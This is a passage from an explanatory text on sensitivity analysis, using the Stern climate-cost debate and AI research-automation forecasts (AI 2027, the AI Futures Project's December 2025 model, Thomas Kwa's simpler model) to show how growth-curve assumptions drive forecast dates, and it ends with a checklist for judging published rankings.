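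The economist John Quiggin defended Stern in *Sensitivity analysis* (2006), arguing that the tests had shown the pure rate of time preference to be the crucial parameter. Quiggin also argued that much existing work on fairness between generations makes sense only with assumptions like Stern's. Other defenders said that the case for limiting climate change never rested on cost-benefit analysis alone.

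Saltelli and D'Hombres are right that the tests could not produce an agreed cost, but Quiggin's point still counts against their title, because finding the parameter behind a disagreement is useful. More modelling would not have resolved the dispute over how much weight people should give to future generations, because that cannot be determined from climate data. Research could narrow the disagreement over how well people will adapt, which is largely a factual question.

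### Forecasts of when AI will automate AI research

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI rapidly takes over AI research. One of the models behind it extrapolated AI's time horizon, the length of task that AI can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. The modellers thought the horizon might grow superexponentially, with each doubling taking less time than the one before. With this assumption and the other inputs at their medians, the model's forecast for the arrival of a superhuman coder was January 2027, compared with September 2028 under ordinary exponential growth.

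Later in 2025 the blogger titotal argued that the modellers had too little evidence for the curve they assumed. An invented example shows why the curve matters so much. Suppose AI can complete four-hour tasks, and automating research requires it to complete tasks that take about 65 working years. That is 15 doublings away. Suppose also that the first doubling takes six months.

| Length of each doubling compared with the last | First 3 doublings | All 15 doublings |
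|---|---|---|
| 20% shorter | 15 months | 2.4 years |
| 10% shorter | 16 months | 4.0 years |
| The same | 18 months | 7.5 years |
| 10% longer | 20 months | 15.9 years |

After three doublings, the four curves are about five months apart, a gap that measurement error could easily hide, but their forecasts differ by more than 13 years. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, even an infinite number of doublings takes only five years, so the horizon needed for automation hardly affects the date.

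The AI Futures Project released a replacement model in December 2025. With median inputs, it predicted a superhuman coder in December 2031, about five years later than the superexponential version of the first model. The modellers attributed about one year of the delay to new parameter estimates, two to a smaller speed-up from AI before full automation, one to slower growth in computing power and staff, and one to including the computing power that experiments need.

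Most of the delay therefore came from changing the model, not from new data. The first model implicitly assumed that software progress doesn't get harder as it continues, which the modellers said they hadn't realised. A sensitivity analysis of the first model's inputs could not have exposed this assumption, because no input represented it. Someone looking for assumptions under the second rule might have found it.

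The replacement came with its own sensitivity analysis, and its website has sliders for the most influential inputs. In February 2026 Thomas Kwa of METR, an organisation that tests AI capabilities, criticised the AI Futures model and proposed an alternative in *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*. Kwa pointed out that the AI Futures model has 33 parameters and is extremely sensitive to the one that controls whether time horizons grow superexponentially. Changing that parameter alone could move the date of an "automated coder", which can do all of an AI project's coding, from 2028 to 2049.

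The developers' own figures show a smaller effect in some cases:

| Settings in the AI Futures model | Automated coder arrives |
|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo's settings, with superexponential growth | 2029 |
| The same, with exponential growth | 2034 |
| The same, with exponential growth and a doubling time of about 4 months | 2030 |
| Default settings, with growth close to exponential | 2040 |

Kokotajlo is one of the model's developers. The figures don't contradict Kwa's, because the effect of the growth assumption depends on the other inputs. If horizons are already doubling quickly, AI can arrive early with little further acceleration. Anyone who quotes a single figure for this parameter should therefore give the other settings too.

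The developers had already answered similar objections to the December model. They argued that AI will eventually outperform people at tasks of any length, so the time horizon must at some point become infinite, which never happens under exponential growth. Users who disagree can select exponential growth. The developers also said that the model uses the time horizon only to estimate how much effective computing power an automated coder would need. They wanted to estimate this in other ways too, but didn't have time.

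One reader noticed that switching to exponential growth also lengthened the next stage, between automated coder and superintelligence, from 2.7 years to more than 4. One developer suspected that the later start was responsible, because computing power would be growing more slowly by then. The developer checked this by changing a different input to delay the start, and the stage took almost exactly as long as it had under exponential growth. This test of the mechanism was more informative than another ranking would have been.

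Kwa's alternative has eight parameters and doesn't use time horizons. In this model, the fraction of AI research that AI can automate rises along an S-shaped curve as effective computing power (computing power multiplied by software efficiency) increases. The people doing the remaining tasks set the pace, so if AI automates a fraction f of the work, labour becomes 1/(1 − f) times as productive. Labour is therefore twice as productive at 50% automation and 100 times as productive at 99%. The median simulation reaches 99% automation in 2032.

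This model is easier to audit, but it doesn't settle the argument about the growth curve, because Kwa deliberately made the conservative assumption that time horizons don't grow superexponentially. It also forecasts a different event, since an automated coder does all the coding, whereas AI never automates all the work in Kwa's model. Kwa took many of the parameter ranges from other AI forecasting models or from conversations with colleagues, so the similar dates are not independent confirmation. They do show that a forecast in the early 2030s doesn't require superexponential growth.

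METR's sensitivity analysis sets one parameter at a time but lets the others vary across their ranges, so it avoids the usual weakness of one-at-a-time tests. Two parameters stand out: how quickly software improvements become harder to find, and how much more capable AI must become to automate more of the work. Under the published equation, going from 50% to 99% automation requires about 1,000 times as much effective computing power at one end of Kwa's range for the second parameter, and about 240 million times as much at the other. At the growth rate Kwa assumes for January 2026, these increases would take 2.7 and 7.5 years. The uncertainty has moved from the shape of the time-horizon curve to the link between AI's capabilities and the work it can take over.

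Recent data did not settle the shape of the curve either. In December 2025 Kokotajlo noted that time horizons had grown faster since 2024, doubling about every four months, which could be an early sign of superexponential growth. But Kokotajlo leaned towards attributing the speedup to AI companies rapidly increasing reinforcement learning (training by trial and error). Progress on other benchmarks had sped up too, although the argument for superexponential growth doesn't apply to them. The companies could not keep up that increase for long, so on this view growth should slow again.

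Kwa and Kokotajlo both thought a direct measure of how much AI speeds up people's work would be a better guide than time horizons. The sensitivity analyses showed how much the forecasts depended on the choice of growth curve and why a more direct measurement would be valuable, but they did not show which curve was right.

### Questions to ask about a published ranking

A reader can put these questions to any ranking of what drives a model's result:

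1. What output does the ranking explain, and is it the one that matters for the decision? Two models may appear to agree on a date while forecasting different events.
2. Does "driver" mean a contribution to the risk, to the uncertainty about it, or to the chance of changing the decision?
3. Who chose the ranges, and what evidence supports them? If an opponent's ranges would change the order, the ranking mainly reflects the choice of ranges.
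4. Did the inputs vary together? If not, would the top input still come first with the other inputs at different values?
5. Which assumptions did the modellers fix or build into the structure? None of these can appear in the ranking, however important they are.
6. Would the order survive a new random sample or a different group of experts?
7. Can someone outside the team rerun the analysis, and did the team publish it before critics asked for it?
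8. Could evidence settle the value of the top-ranked input, or does the choice depend on ethics?
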